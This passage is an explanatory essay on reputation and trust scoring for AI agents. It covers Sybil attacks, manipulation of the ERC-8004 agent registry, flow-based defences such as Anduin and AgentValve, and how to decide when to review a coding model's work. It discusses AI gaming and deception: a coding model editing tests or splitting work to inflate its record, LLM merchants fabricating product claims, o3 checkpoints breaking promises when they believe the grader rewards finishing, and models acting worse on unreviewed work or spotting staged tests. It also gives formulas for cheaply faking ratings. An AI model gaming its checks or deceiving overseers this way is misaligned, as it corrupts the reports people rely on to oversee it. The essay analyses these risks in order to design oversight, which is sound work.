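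Sellers can also buy reviews from real people. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewer bought the product and posted a five-star review, and the seller refunded the purchase. Average ratings rose, but only for a short time. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many of the products were poor. Ordinary customers eventually corrected the ratings, a correction that a market with few real customers would lack.

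### Identities without a central authority

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed why fake identities are hard to keep out. Someone who meets others only through a network sees identities, such as cryptographic keys, but not who is behind them. If no trusted authority checks that each party has only one identity, the observer has to test identities directly or accept those that others vouch for.

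A useful test for false identities is one that a single party could not pass under two names. An observer might send every identity a different puzzle at the same time, each taking an ordinary computer a minute to solve, and require all the answers within that minute. A party with 1,000 computers can still pass as 1,000 identities. If the observer tests newcomers one at a time, a party with one computer can pass as any number of them, because it can finish one puzzle before starting the next.

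Requiring members to vouch for new identities doesn't solve the problem. If an identity needs ten members to vouch for it, ten colluding members can vouch for as many fakes as they like. Even one ordinary computer can obtain 100 identities in a network of 1,000 honest members by presenting a different identity to each group of ten. The members can prevent this only by all testing identities at the same moment. Douceur concludes that a system is safe only if members have nearly equal resources, everyone tests identities simultaneously, and more members must vouch for each identity than there are dishonest members. He concludes that a large system can't realistically meet these conditions.

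*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. It also notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. A company buying a coding model can rely on the developer's legal identity instead, but an open registry of AI agents usually has no such check because its designers want anyone to be able to join.

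### Why symmetric scores fail

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function can always stop members from improving their rank by creating fake identities, or Sybils (summarised in Loiseau, *Network Economics*, 2016). A reputation function takes a network of who trusts whom, and how much, and gives every member a score. As Traupman explains, it is symmetric if relabelling the members leaves their reputations unchanged, so the score depends only on the pattern of ratings. Symmetric functions are a large class that includes PageRank, the method Google introduced for ranking web pages.

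The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose a registry has 1,000 members and the attacker ranks 600th. The attacker creates 1,000 fake identities and makes them rate one another in exactly the pattern of the real ratings. The network now has two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give the copy of the top member the same score as the original. The attacker therefore owns an identity that ties for first place, although no real member has ever rated it. Loiseau notes that the theorem holds even if the attacker may add only one identity, though that version needs a different argument.

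The theorem does not apply if an overseer computes trust starting from members it has chosen, as EigenTrust does with its pre-trusted peers. No trust flows from those members to the copied half of the network, so everyone in that half scores zero.

Maximum-flow scores also start from a fixed point, the overseer. Each trust value acts as the capacity of a pipe, and an agent's score is the most that could flow to it from the overseer. If real members trust the attacker's identities with 8 units in total, none of those identities can score above 8, however much trust they give one another.

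Loiseau adds that this protects the size of a score but not the ranking. An attacker can't raise its own flow, but it can overtake rivals by cutting off the trust that reaches them through it. PathRank, which scores each agent by its best single path from the starting point, protects the ranking too. Anyone whose best path runs through the attacker already ranks below it, so the attacker gains nothing by cutting them off.

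The drawback of these guarantees is that two overseers with different starting points get different scores, and an agent that no path reaches has no score. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) propose stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do work for one another.

### The ratings on ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the public registry standard for AI agents, is an example of a system where identities are nearly free. In a study that appeared in June 2026, Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the launch on each blockchain (29 January 2026 for Ethereum, 3 February for the other two) to 13 May. They also collected the files that the entries link to, the transaction fees, and payments to agents through x402.

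A rating on ERC-8004 is a number with two optional labels. The software rejects ratings from an agent's owner or authorised operators, but an owner can simply open another account. Anyone who wants a score chooses which reviewers and labels to include and gets back a plain average. The specification itself warns that averaging over all reviewers invites Sybil attacks, and it leaves the filtering to users and outside services. Xiong and colleagues asked whether the ratings could already serve as a trust score. They set four conditions:

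- the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale;
- a few false ratings can't move the score arbitrarily;
- each rating reflects a real dealing with the agent;
- manipulating a score costs more than it earns.

The ratings met none of these requirements, and averaging them would be meaningless because they used different scales and measured different things. Some reviewers gave ratings labeled "review" on a scale from 0 to 5, and others used 0 to 100. All 2,946 ratings labeled "trade" on Base were 0, and all 957 labeled "miner-vouch" were 1. Another 730 recorded revenue, with values up to about 5,000.

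There was also little sign that reviewers had used the agents. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing where each reviewer's money came from. A new blockchain account usually needs a small amount of currency to pay fees, and the public record shows who first sent it. If several reviewers traced back to the same first sender, the researchers flagged them all.

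| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

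The flagged ratings on Ethereum look like ballot stuffing. Among agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised an agent's average by a median of 11 points. The effect was strongest for agents that offered a working service, which are the ones a customer might choose.

On BSC, the flagged ratings lowered the average by a median of 9.1 points. Twenty reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 of the 29,444 ratings there, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. Repeatedly giving a score of 70 would be an odd way to promote or damage an agent, and an automated rating service that runs several accounts could produce the same pattern.

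### Could the test flag innocent reviewers?

Sharing a funder doesn't prove that two reviewers are the same person. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, and two strangers whose withdrawals come from the same exchange-owned account would share a funder. The test excludes funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but exchanges often send withdrawals from ordinary accounts. A company that gives new users a little money for fees would also make its customers look like one party. Xiong and colleagues reasonably call the groups candidates for coordination.

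The effect of wrongly flagging honest reviewers depends on the blockchain. Suppose the test catches 95% of real Sybils. If it never flags an honest reviewer, the true share of Sybils is 77% on Ethereum, 62% on BSC and 95% on Base. If it flags half of all honest reviewers, the shares are 52%, 20% and 90%. The estimate for Base therefore stays high even with a high error rate, although it would drop to 71% if the test flagged four in five honest reviewers. The estimate for BSC is much less certain, and is based on only 76 reviewers.

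Running the same test on accounts that have never rated an agent would help settle the question. If the test linked most of 3,073 such accounts on Base, a shared funder would be weak evidence.

The funding test can also miss Sybils. In the most blatant case on Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them then did nothing more. The operator had sent the money through a smart contract, which the test ignores, so Xiong and colleagues had to trace the person behind the contract separately. An attacker could also fund each account with a separate withdrawal from a large exchange, which would make the accounts hard to tell from those of the exchange's other customers.

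### How many false ratings it takes

ERC-8004 accepts ratings as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative, so one rating is enough to move any average. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, an attacker who wants a mean of τ submits a single rating of

(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*.

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have brought its mean down to 0.

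Limiting ratings to a range from 0 to 100 prevents this but still leaves the mean easy to move. Suppose an agent has three ratings that average 80, and the attacker wants 90. The three ratings fall short of 90 by 30 points in total, and each false rating of 100 supplies 10 points above it. Three false ratings are therefore enough. In general, the attacker needs

*k* = *n*(τ − *m*) / (100 − τ)

top ratings, rounded up. Reaching 95 in the same example takes nine.

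Xiong and colleagues applied this formula to labels that seemed to use a scale from 0 to 100. On each blockchain, the median agent needed one top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. The median attack therefore costs the fee for one rating. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70, or 259 times that fee. But past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker would gain, so the comparison shows that manipulation is cheap, but not that it is profitable.

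Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme ratings. The median helps less when there are few ratings. If the agent's three ratings are 75, 80 and 85, three added ratings of 100 bring the median to 92.5, so the attacker needs as many fake ratings as with the mean.

With many ratings, the median can be much harder to move than the mean. If an agent has 100 ratings of 89, ten top ratings raise the mean to 90, but the median stays at 89 until the attacker has added 100 top ratings. The median gives even more protection against bad-mouthing. If all 100 ratings are 95, six zeros bring the mean below 90, but the median stays at 95 until the attacker has added 100 zeros.

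However, once false ratings outnumber honest ones, the attacker can set the median. On BSC and Base, flagged reviewers wrote more than 90% of the ratings. The median also works only for graded ratings. If the coding team recorded each change as 1 for sound or 0 for faulty, a model that was right 51% of the time and one that was right 99% of the time would both have a median of 1.

### Proof of purchase and limits per reviewer

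An obvious defence is to accept ratings only from real customers. ERC-8004 has an optional field for proof of payment, but nothing checks what a reviewer enters. On Base, the test flagged 92.6% of the ratings submitted with a claimed proof of payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

Checking proofs of payment would help detect fake reviews, but it is difficult. Of the 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 led to the same shared escrow account. Those payments may be genuine, but they don't show which agent received the money.

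Even a verified payment doesn't prove that a review is honest, because an agent's owner can pay the agent from a second account and get the money back. Ramji and colleagues put the average fee for settling an x402 payment at $0.017, so a false rating with a real payment behind it would cost about two cents. A marketplace commission raises that cost. At 10%, each false review of a $50 job costs the seller $5. The Amazon sellers who refunded their reviewers accepted such costs, so a purchase requirement reduces fake reviews but doesn't end them.

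Another defence is to limit each reviewer's influence. Xiong and colleagues found up to 1,181 ratings of the same agent by a single reviewer. Counting only one rating of each agent from each reviewer would cut the 21,863 ratings by the group of twenty on BSC to about 2,800. It would remove none of the 800 ratings from the 80 accounts on Base, because each account rated each of its ten agents once.

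Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest capping the influence of each funder. This would work against the 80 accounts if the cap also covered people who fund accounts through contracts. But the funding test can wrongly group strangers who used the same exchange, and under the cap they would have to share one reviewer's influence.

### Scores that follow the money

Defences like the funding test get weaker once attackers know how they work. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) observed that many reputation systems depend on secret algorithms, low stakes or outside information about who is malicious, and compared this to cryptography before it had a formal theory. Two systems from late 2026 instead use flow through a network to limit what an attacker can achieve, even one who knows all the rules.

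Anduin, which Ramji and colleagues published in November, rates a provider by following payments from the buyer requesting the rating. Suppose that buyer has paid $4 to a translation service. Another customer has paid $8 to the same service and $8 to a new provider, and a third customer has paid $1 to each. The strictest version of Anduin rates the new provider 4, because the buyer's own spending limits the rating. The version that performed best multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of customers who have paid both providers, which raises the limit and the rating to 8.

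An attacker can create fake customers and have them pay its own service any amount, since the money comes back. But to connect those customers to the buyer, it has to pay services the buyer already uses, and it doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues proved that the attacker's rating can never exceed the total of those payments, however many identities it creates.

The test of Anduin covered 813 buyers who were about to pay a provider they had never used. The table compares Anduin with two simpler rules, one that counts all of a provider's customers and one that counts only those who share a provider with the buyer.

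| Rule | Buyers whose next new provider came first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Anduin, best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Anduin predicts about as well as counting shared customers, but manipulating it costs 23 times as much. That cost, $8,259, is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days. Targeting a single rich buyer is much cheaper. Ranking first for the biggest spender costs $291, or 2.3% of the $12,612 that buyer had spent. The true cost may be even lower if the attacker can use or resell the services it has to buy.

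The results are also weak evidence of quality. The test was to predict which provider a buyer would pay next, and a popular provider can still do poor work. The 813 buyers were fewer than 1% of the 136,646 in the data, because most of the others didn't return in the following month or didn't try an established provider that was new to them. A buyer with no payment history gets no ratings. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the services the buyer already uses, so it doesn't cover a provider that serves customers well for a while in order to promote a bad one.

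*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) uses flow to decide whether a payment may go ahead. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment needs paths with enough unused trust from payer to recipient. The system reserves that trust until the payer reports on the result. A good report releases it and adds trust in the recipient equal to the payment, while a bad report permanently removes the reserved trust.

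If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to a group of dishonest ones, they can have at most $20 at risk with the group at any moment, however many identities the group has. In tests, adding 10,000 fake identities left this limit unchanged. Under a rule that allowed larger payments to agents with more positive reports, the amount at risk grew 10,000-fold.

AgentValve also limits bad-mouthing. A malicious buyer can use up honest agents' trust in one another by filing false complaints, but it first has to pay honest agents to get a connection to them. If the longest permitted path has ten links, each dollar it pays can destroy at most nine dollars of trust.

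Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on losses applies only to a single moment. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the system releases the trust and the same provider can cheat again. This would be a serious gap for code, where faults can take weeks to appear.

AgentValve also needs a well-connected network and some honest agents to start from. Zhang and colleagues built a test network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from real Ethereum payments. AgentValve could approve at most 50 of 100 sample payments on this network, and no choice of paths would have been enough for 44 of the others. Approving a common payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum, while the median payment in Anduin's data was one cent. AgentValve therefore makes sense only for larger purchases, unless it runs on a cheaper blockchain.

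### When an organisation uses only its own logs

The coding team can avoid most of these attacks by rating the model only on work the team has checked itself. Outsiders then can't submit reports, so buying reviews or creating accounts achieves nothing. The team gives up the evidence witnesses could have provided, and it still has to keep its own log accurate.

The model may be able to influence what goes into the log. If the log counts a change as sound when the automatic tests pass, a model that can edit the tests can add successes to its own record. It can also raise its score without breaking any rule. If the team scores each change separately, the model can split some of its easy work into tiny edits and so add 40 sound changes to the log. A record of 57 sound changes in 60 then becomes 97 in 100, and the score rises from 0.935 to 0.961 with no improvement in the work. The team can prevent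 this by scoring whole tasks and by keeping the tests and the log where the model can't change them.

AI reviewers can also create something close to a Sybil problem by accident. If three reviewers each accepted 58.6% of wrong patches, like those that Shen and colleagues tested, and made independent mistakes, all three would accept a wrong patch about 20% of the time. Three copies of one reviewer that always agreed would all accept it 58.6% of the time, but the log would show three approvals in either case. The team should count copies as one reviewer until it has evidence that they make different mistakes.

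People inside the organisation may also have reasons to distort the record. A manager who chose the model may want it to look good, and a programmer who dislikes it can blame it for faults in other people's code. Three falsely recorded failures are enough to bring the model's score below 0.90. The team can record who judged each change and have someone else recheck a random sample. If a tenth of the entries are false, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them and takes ten hours to recheck.

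## When the rated model changes its behaviour to suit the rating

A score based on an accurate log can still mislead, because an agent may behave well only until its good score is worth exploiting. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and withdrew just before paying. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a reputation is an asset its owner can cash in through a single profitable fraud. Building a good score and then exploiting it is known as on-off behaviour.

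*The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) distinguishes two ways ratings can protect a buyer. They help the buyer predict what kind of seller this is, and they give the seller a reason to behave well, since buyers will avoid a known cheat. That incentive can make prediction harder, because an agent that behaves well only to protect its score may stop when the score no longer matters to it.

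### Weighting outcomes by what was at stake

Suppose a seller has completed 1,000 honest sales of $10 each. Its beta score is 1,001/1,002, or 0.999. It then takes $135,805 for a fake painting, and the score drops to 1,001/1,003, or 0.998, because the formula counts the fraud as one failure in 1,001 sales. A forgetting factor of 0.98 helps only a little, as the score then falls from 0.98 to 0.96.

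An obvious repair is to weight sales by their value. In *Bayesian game theory in practice*, Nurmi (2005) divides the value of a seller's honest sales by the value of all its sales. After the fraud, the seller's score is 10,000/145,805, or 0.07. The coding team could similarly give a payment change ten times the weight of any other change. With 7 of 8 payment changes and 50 of 52 others sound, the model's score would be 121/134, or 0.90, instead of 0.935.

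However, the weighted score falls only after the buyer has lost the money. Just before the fraud, the seller has a perfect score under either formula. A buyer could have noticed that the painting cost more than 13 times as much as everything the seller had ever sold, but a score between 0 and 1 doesn't show that comparison.

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested Trunits, a system that does make the comparison. A seller needs enough trust units to cover the value of each sale. The market operator holds those units until the buyer reports back, much as AgentValve reserves trust for a payment. The seller gets the units back with extra if the sale was honest, and loses them if it was not. If the painting seller had earned one unit per dollar of honest sales, it would have had 10,000 units, too few to offer the painting.

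Kerr and Cohen simulated a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a deliberate strategy. Buyers learned whether a seller had cheated them 14 days after each sale, and always reported it truthfully. The table gives the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's.

| Strategy | Beta | TRAVOS | Trunits |
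|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random half the time | 63% | 58% | 0% |
| Be honest on small sales and cheat on large ones | 126% | 225% | 35% |
| Be honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, then open new accounts | 59% | 74% | 101% |
| Always cheat, and keep opening new accounts | 229% | 310% | 292% |

Researchers usually simulate random cheating, which Beta and TRAVOS both made unprofitable. Both failed against sellers that cheated only on large sales. TRAVOS did worse because its buyers stop asking other buyers for reports once they have enough experience of their own, so a buyer with a long history of satisfactory small purchases ignored others' warnings.

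Trunits handled the large sales well but failed against new accounts, because it gave every newcomer some units to start with. A seller whose business stays the same size also keeps earning units it doesn't need, so it can lose some by cheating and still have enough for its usual sales. Similarly, the coding team's model could earn permission to do something dangerous by accumulating a good record, even if the team weights that record by stakes. Ten thousand sound corrections to documentation should not earn it unsupervised access to the customer database, however the team weights the two.

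### Losing trust faster than gaining it

Another common proposal is to make trust slow to build and quick to lose. Bin Yu and Munindar Singh published such a rule in 2000, which keeps trust between −1 and 1. In *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, Salehi-Abari and White set the rule's rate of loss at ten times its rate of gain and tested it against a "con-man" that repeats a cycle of several good acts followed by one betrayal.

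The rule still failed when the betrayals were far enough apart. With the settings used, each good act closes 5% of the gap between the current trust value and 1. If trust is above 0.5, a betrayal doubles that gap. Fourteen good acts are enough to halve it again, so a con-man that waits at least that long between betrayals loses no trust in the long run. With 20 good acts per cycle, the victim's trust just before each of the first four betrayals rises from 0.64 to 0.74, 0.82 and 0.87. FIRE did no better in the same test. Its direct-experience score for the con-man, also with 20 good acts per cycle, never fell below 0.72 on a scale from −1 to 1.

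In Salehi-Abari and White's solution, each betrayal increases the penalty for the next one and slows the recovery of trust afterwards. With this change, the con-man ended up with a low score at every cycle length they tried, from 5 to 40 good acts, although longer cycles took longer to detect. They aim to stop the trick from working repeatedly and don't claim to catch the first betrayal.

This rule would suit an AI model poorly if it applied to every fault. A coding model that makes honest mistakes in 5% of its changes averages one fault in every 20, which is almost the same pattern as a con-man with 20 good acts per cycle. The rule would probably drive the model's score down too, even though the model had not changed and a 95% success rate might be useful. The team could reserve the harsher treatment for acts that are hard to explain as mistakes, such as editing a test to hide a fault, but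 somebody would then have to judge each case, which isn't necessary when only counting successes and failures.

### When a good name is worth keeping

Whether an agent has a reason to cheat depends on what its good name is worth. Suppose a good name earns the agent an extra π in each period, and the agent values a dollar in the next period at δ dollars now, where δ is below 1. If it cheats, it gains *g* once and loses its good name for ever. The loss is

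δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ / (1 − δ),

so honesty pays as long as *g* is smaller than this. With δ at 0.95 and π at $100, the limit is $1,900. An agent in this position would resist a temptation of $1,500 every time and give in to one of $2,000. To resist $135,805, its good name would have to earn it almost $7,150 per period.

The weight δ also has to account for the chance that the relationship continues. If the agent's career has a 10% chance of ending in each period for some other reason, δ falls to 0.855 and the limit to $590. An agent that knows it is making its last sale has no future sales to lose, whatever the rating formula.

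Imperfect checking lowers the limit further. Suppose the overseer notices only 55% of betrayals, the share of wrong patches the best AI reviewer caught in the study by Shen and colleagues. The expected loss from one betrayal is then 55% of $1,900, or $1,045.

Honesty also has to be the better option when cheating is most tempting, not just on average. Cabral shows this with a borrower whose investment opportunities vary. When returns are low, repaying the loan and staying in business is less attractive than running off with the money, so a lender that could safely lend the full amount if returns were constant may have to lend less in bad periods. An overseer can similarly reduce what an agent could gain or damage when misbehaviour would benefit it most.

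Harsh punishment can deter cheating, but it also hurts honest agents, who sometimes fail by accident. Cabral considers a seller that can save effort by supplying worthless goods. Suppose a working product is worth 1 to the buyer and costs the seller 0.5 to make, and 5% of honestly made products break anyway. With δ at 0.95, a boycott of two periods after each breakdown is enough to deter cheating. The relationship is then worth about 8% less to an honest seller than it would be if buyers never punished breakdowns. A permanent boycott would also deter cheating, but an honest seller would lose about half the value of the relationship. An overseer that permanently abandons a model after one fault can similarly lose a good model over an ordinary mistake.

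### Why reputations fade

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that this kind of incentive can't last for ever if checks are noisy. In their model, a long-lived player faces a series of partners who each play once. The player may be a committed type, which behaves in a fixed way, or a normal type, which does whatever benefits it most. Partners see earlier results but not the player's actions, and any result can follow any action.

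A normal player can profit for a long time by acting like a committed one. But if a normal player wouldn't choose the committed behaviour in a single encounter, its partners almost certainly learn eventually that it is normal, and the reputation disappears. This holds in every equilibrium of the game, however much the player values the future.

A strong reputation makes each new result less important. In the beta score, for example, one failure after ten successes lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.85, while one failure after 1,000 successes lowers it by only 0.001. A normal player with an excellent reputation therefore loses almost nothing by cheating slightly, and it keeps doing so. Each lapse looks like bad luck, but together they eventually reveal what kind of player it is. With perfect monitoring, a reputation can last, because even one lapse would expose the player.

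Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need a continual source of new uncertainty, such as a player's type that can change over time. Partners then have a reason to keep watching recent results. Forgetting factors and fresh records for new model versions have the same effect. Besides tracking changes in reliability, they keep the next outcome important to an agent whose behaviour depends on its score. The theorem doesn't apply to a model whose behaviour doesn't depend on its rating, and such a model's record can stay informative indefinitely.

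### Penalising merchants that invent claims

Language models don't necessarily respond to incentives the way game theory assumes players do. A July 2026 study, *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested whether a reputation penalty would make them more honest. Models acted as merchants and wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true features, and could add further claims. The researchers counted a claim as fabricated if the full product record didn't support it.

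Under competitive pressure, the models invented claims in 63% to 80% of listings, even though their instructions told them to be honest. Rewording the instruction helped only when the new wording warned of the reputation penalty, and only for two of the four models. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell to 48% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 43%, while Llama 3.3's was still 72% and Gemma 3's was 81%. All four models are much older than the leading models of late 2026, so these rates may be out of date.

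The platform in the study can't check claims against the truth. It sees only complaints, some of which come from buyers who complain by mistake. After each round it lowers the merchant's reputation by

penalty = *c*(1 + *kr*) × max(0, *D* − *D*₀).

Here *r* is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and *D* is its complaint rate. A complaint rate up to the allowance *D*₀, about 0.075 in the study, carries no penalty, which protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. The constant *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty, and *k*, about 3.6, makes the penalty increase with reputation. If 17.5% of buyers complain, a merchant with a reputation of 0.2 loses 0.17*c*, and one with a reputation of 0.9 loses 0.42*c*. Reputation recovers gradually between penalties.

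The harsher treatment of trusted merchants compensates for the simulation's assumption that buyers examine these merchants' claims less closely. In the simulation, a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a merchant with the lowest reputation as about one with the highest. The researchers chose this figure rather than measuring it. A real platform would have to estimate it, perhaps by checking a sample of listings itself.

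The penalty alone hardly changed how much the merchants fabricated, although they could see their own star ratings. Behaviour changed only when the researchers added a reflection step. After any round in which a merchant's score fell, the program inserted a short note telling it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have lowered them. The note didn't mention honesty or fabrication. As a control, other merchants received a generic note of the same length at the same times, which had almost no effect.

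Without memory, merchants became more honest after their score dropped and started fabricating claims again once it recovered, much like Salehi-Abari and White's con-man. The researchers then gave merchants a memory by keeping a note of the lesson in their instructions for the rest of the run. Together, the penalty and the note lowered fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Llama's fabrication rate settled at 20% and Gemma's at 16%.

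The full system gave the best combined results for buyers and honest merchants in all four models. Honest merchants kept all their sales, compared with 96% under a beta score and 91% under a flat penalty. Much of that advantage follows from the design, because the allowance was set just above the simulated rate of mistaken complaints. A merchant instructed to fabricate only as much as the allowance permitted misjudged the amount and lost its reputation, but a more capable model might succeed.

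The wording of the note may explain much of the change, and the penalty may mainly determine when the merchant sees it. When the researchers showed the note in every round, merchants became honest even when lying carried no penalty. The researchers attribute the change to self-interest because merchants whose reputation never fell continued to fabricate, but those merchants never received the note either.

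The platform controls the rating, but the seller controls the merchant's instructions, so the seller would have to add the note. A seller that profits from invented claims has little reason to do so. The coding team can add the note itself, because it writes the model's instructions. It could show the model a note after each serious fault and check whether the fault rate falls, without assuming that the model cares about its score.

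### Who feels the penalty when the trustee is a model

The formula for when honesty is the better strategy assumes an agent that remembers its past, expects a future and loses something when its score drops. A coding model may lack all of these. It often starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, and it has access to its score only if someone includes it in the instructions. If the score has no bearing on the model's objective, π is zero, and even a tiny temptation exceeds the limit.

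The team may run dozens of copies of the coding model at once, all with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. This helps with prediction, because a fault by any copy is evidence about the rest. But if a particular situation leads the model to misbehave, every copy that encounters it may do so before anyone finds the first fault. The copies can all fail at about the same time, whereas a human seller who exploits a good reputation has to commit one fraud after another.

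The developer does remember, and does lose money when customers leave. In the formula, π is then the developer's profit from the team's business, or from all its customers if the bad news spreads. This gives the developer a reason to release reliable models, but the developer acts on it through training and product decisions, weeks or months after the fault. The incentive can't restrain the model when the model acts.

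A developer that wants a better score can train the model to make fewer mistakes. It can also train the model directly on the judgements of reviewers or automatic tests, and the model may then learn to produce work that passes review. The two approaches give the same results when reviewers catch every fault, but not when they miss some or when nobody is checking.

### Models that respond to beliefs about their grader

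In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training has this effect. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be the program that scores it in training, a test, or a monitor that watches its work after release. Observing ordinary behaviour isn't enough to detect reward-seeking, because a model that seeks reward and one that follows its developer's intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends.

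The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership want different things. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, the difference shows whose wishes the model follows. Stating the grader's preference in the instructions would have been simpler, but a capable model might recognise that as a test.

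Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then can't finish the work without it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
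|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A reviewer who saw only the 9% for the late version would think that version more honest than the early one. The difference between the two columns grew from 16 to 78 points, which suggests that further training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave a similar result.

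The researchers also used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, to check whether the model had become more obedient to everyone. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided increasingly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the later versions behaved much like the earlier ones. The shift towards the grader was uneven, though, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

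These results come from unfinished versions of one model with deliberately implanted beliefs, so they can't show how often released models behave this way. Højmark and colleagues say their measurements apply only to the kinds of task they tested. Reading a released model's reasoning wouldn't settle the question either, because a model may think about a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader that neither it nor the prompt had mentioned.

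The danger for the coding team is in the changes it doesn't review. Suppose two models each get 57 of 60 reviewed changes right, so their trust scores are identical. One is equally accurate on unreviewed changes, while the other gets only 80% right when it predicts that a change won't be reviewed. In the 150 changes a week that the team leaves unreviewed, the first model produces about 8 faults and the second 30. The random sample protects the team only if the model can't predict which changes will be reviewed.

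### How much a clean record proves

One reason to rely on a model's record is that most known faults look like ordinary mistakes. A coding model misreads a specification, overlooks an unusual input or changes more than the user asked for. Reward Hacking in the Wild collected public complaints, and far more of them were about overeagerness than reward hacking. Complaints are a poor guide to how common each problem is, but nothing in these suggests that models usually save their misbehaviour for valuable tasks. Ordinary mistakes occur in small tasks as well as large ones, so a random sample of recent work predicts them well if the future work is similar. A model also doesn't keep the money from a fraud, so it lacks the motive that the sellers of the painting had.

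A record can only cover situations that have already arisen. If one task in 1,000 gives the model an opportunity to do serious damage, a random sample of 60 has only a 6% chance of including at least one such task. The bounds on rare failures assume that every task in the record tests for the failure, and here hardly any do. This matters even if the model isn't scheming, because it may never have faced an emergency in which breaking a rule was the quickest way to finish.

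If on-off behaviour is a real possibility, a clean record on small tasks provides little reassurance, as Bayes' theorem shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model behaves perfectly on small tasks and betrays its overseer on a large one, and a 99% chance that it is an ordinary model that fails one small task in 1,000. The treacherous model is certain to complete 1,000 small tasks without a fault, while an ordinary model has a 37% chance of doing so. After 1,000 clean tasks, the probability of treachery has risen from 1% to 2.7%. If both kinds of model made mistakes at the same rate, it would stay at 1%. A longer clean record on small tasks would not reduce it in either case.

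The two arguments concern different decisions, and the coding team faces both. The model's score of 0.935 is good evidence about changes like the 60 the team reviewed, and the evidence for treachery in released coding models is too weak to justify ignoring that score. But the score provides almost no evidence about an emergency repair with access to customer records, so the team should decide on that access separately. It could stage such an emergency in a copy of its systems, but a capable model may recognise the exercise. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's and a user's wishes as a test, and chose the user's side. A good result in a staged emergency is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and limiting the model's permissions is still safer.

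## Turning a trust score into a decision about checking

The coding team can decide on access to customer records once, but it has to decide whether to review work 200 times a week. For those decisions, it needs to know what a review costs and how much damage a fault would do, as well as the trust score.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a review costs $40 and catches every fault. Let *p* be the probability that a change is faulty, *c* the cost of a review, and *L* the extra loss if the team discovers the fault after merging the change instead of before. Merging unread costs *pL* on average, so the team should review when *pL* is greater than *c*, or

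*p* > *c* / *L*.

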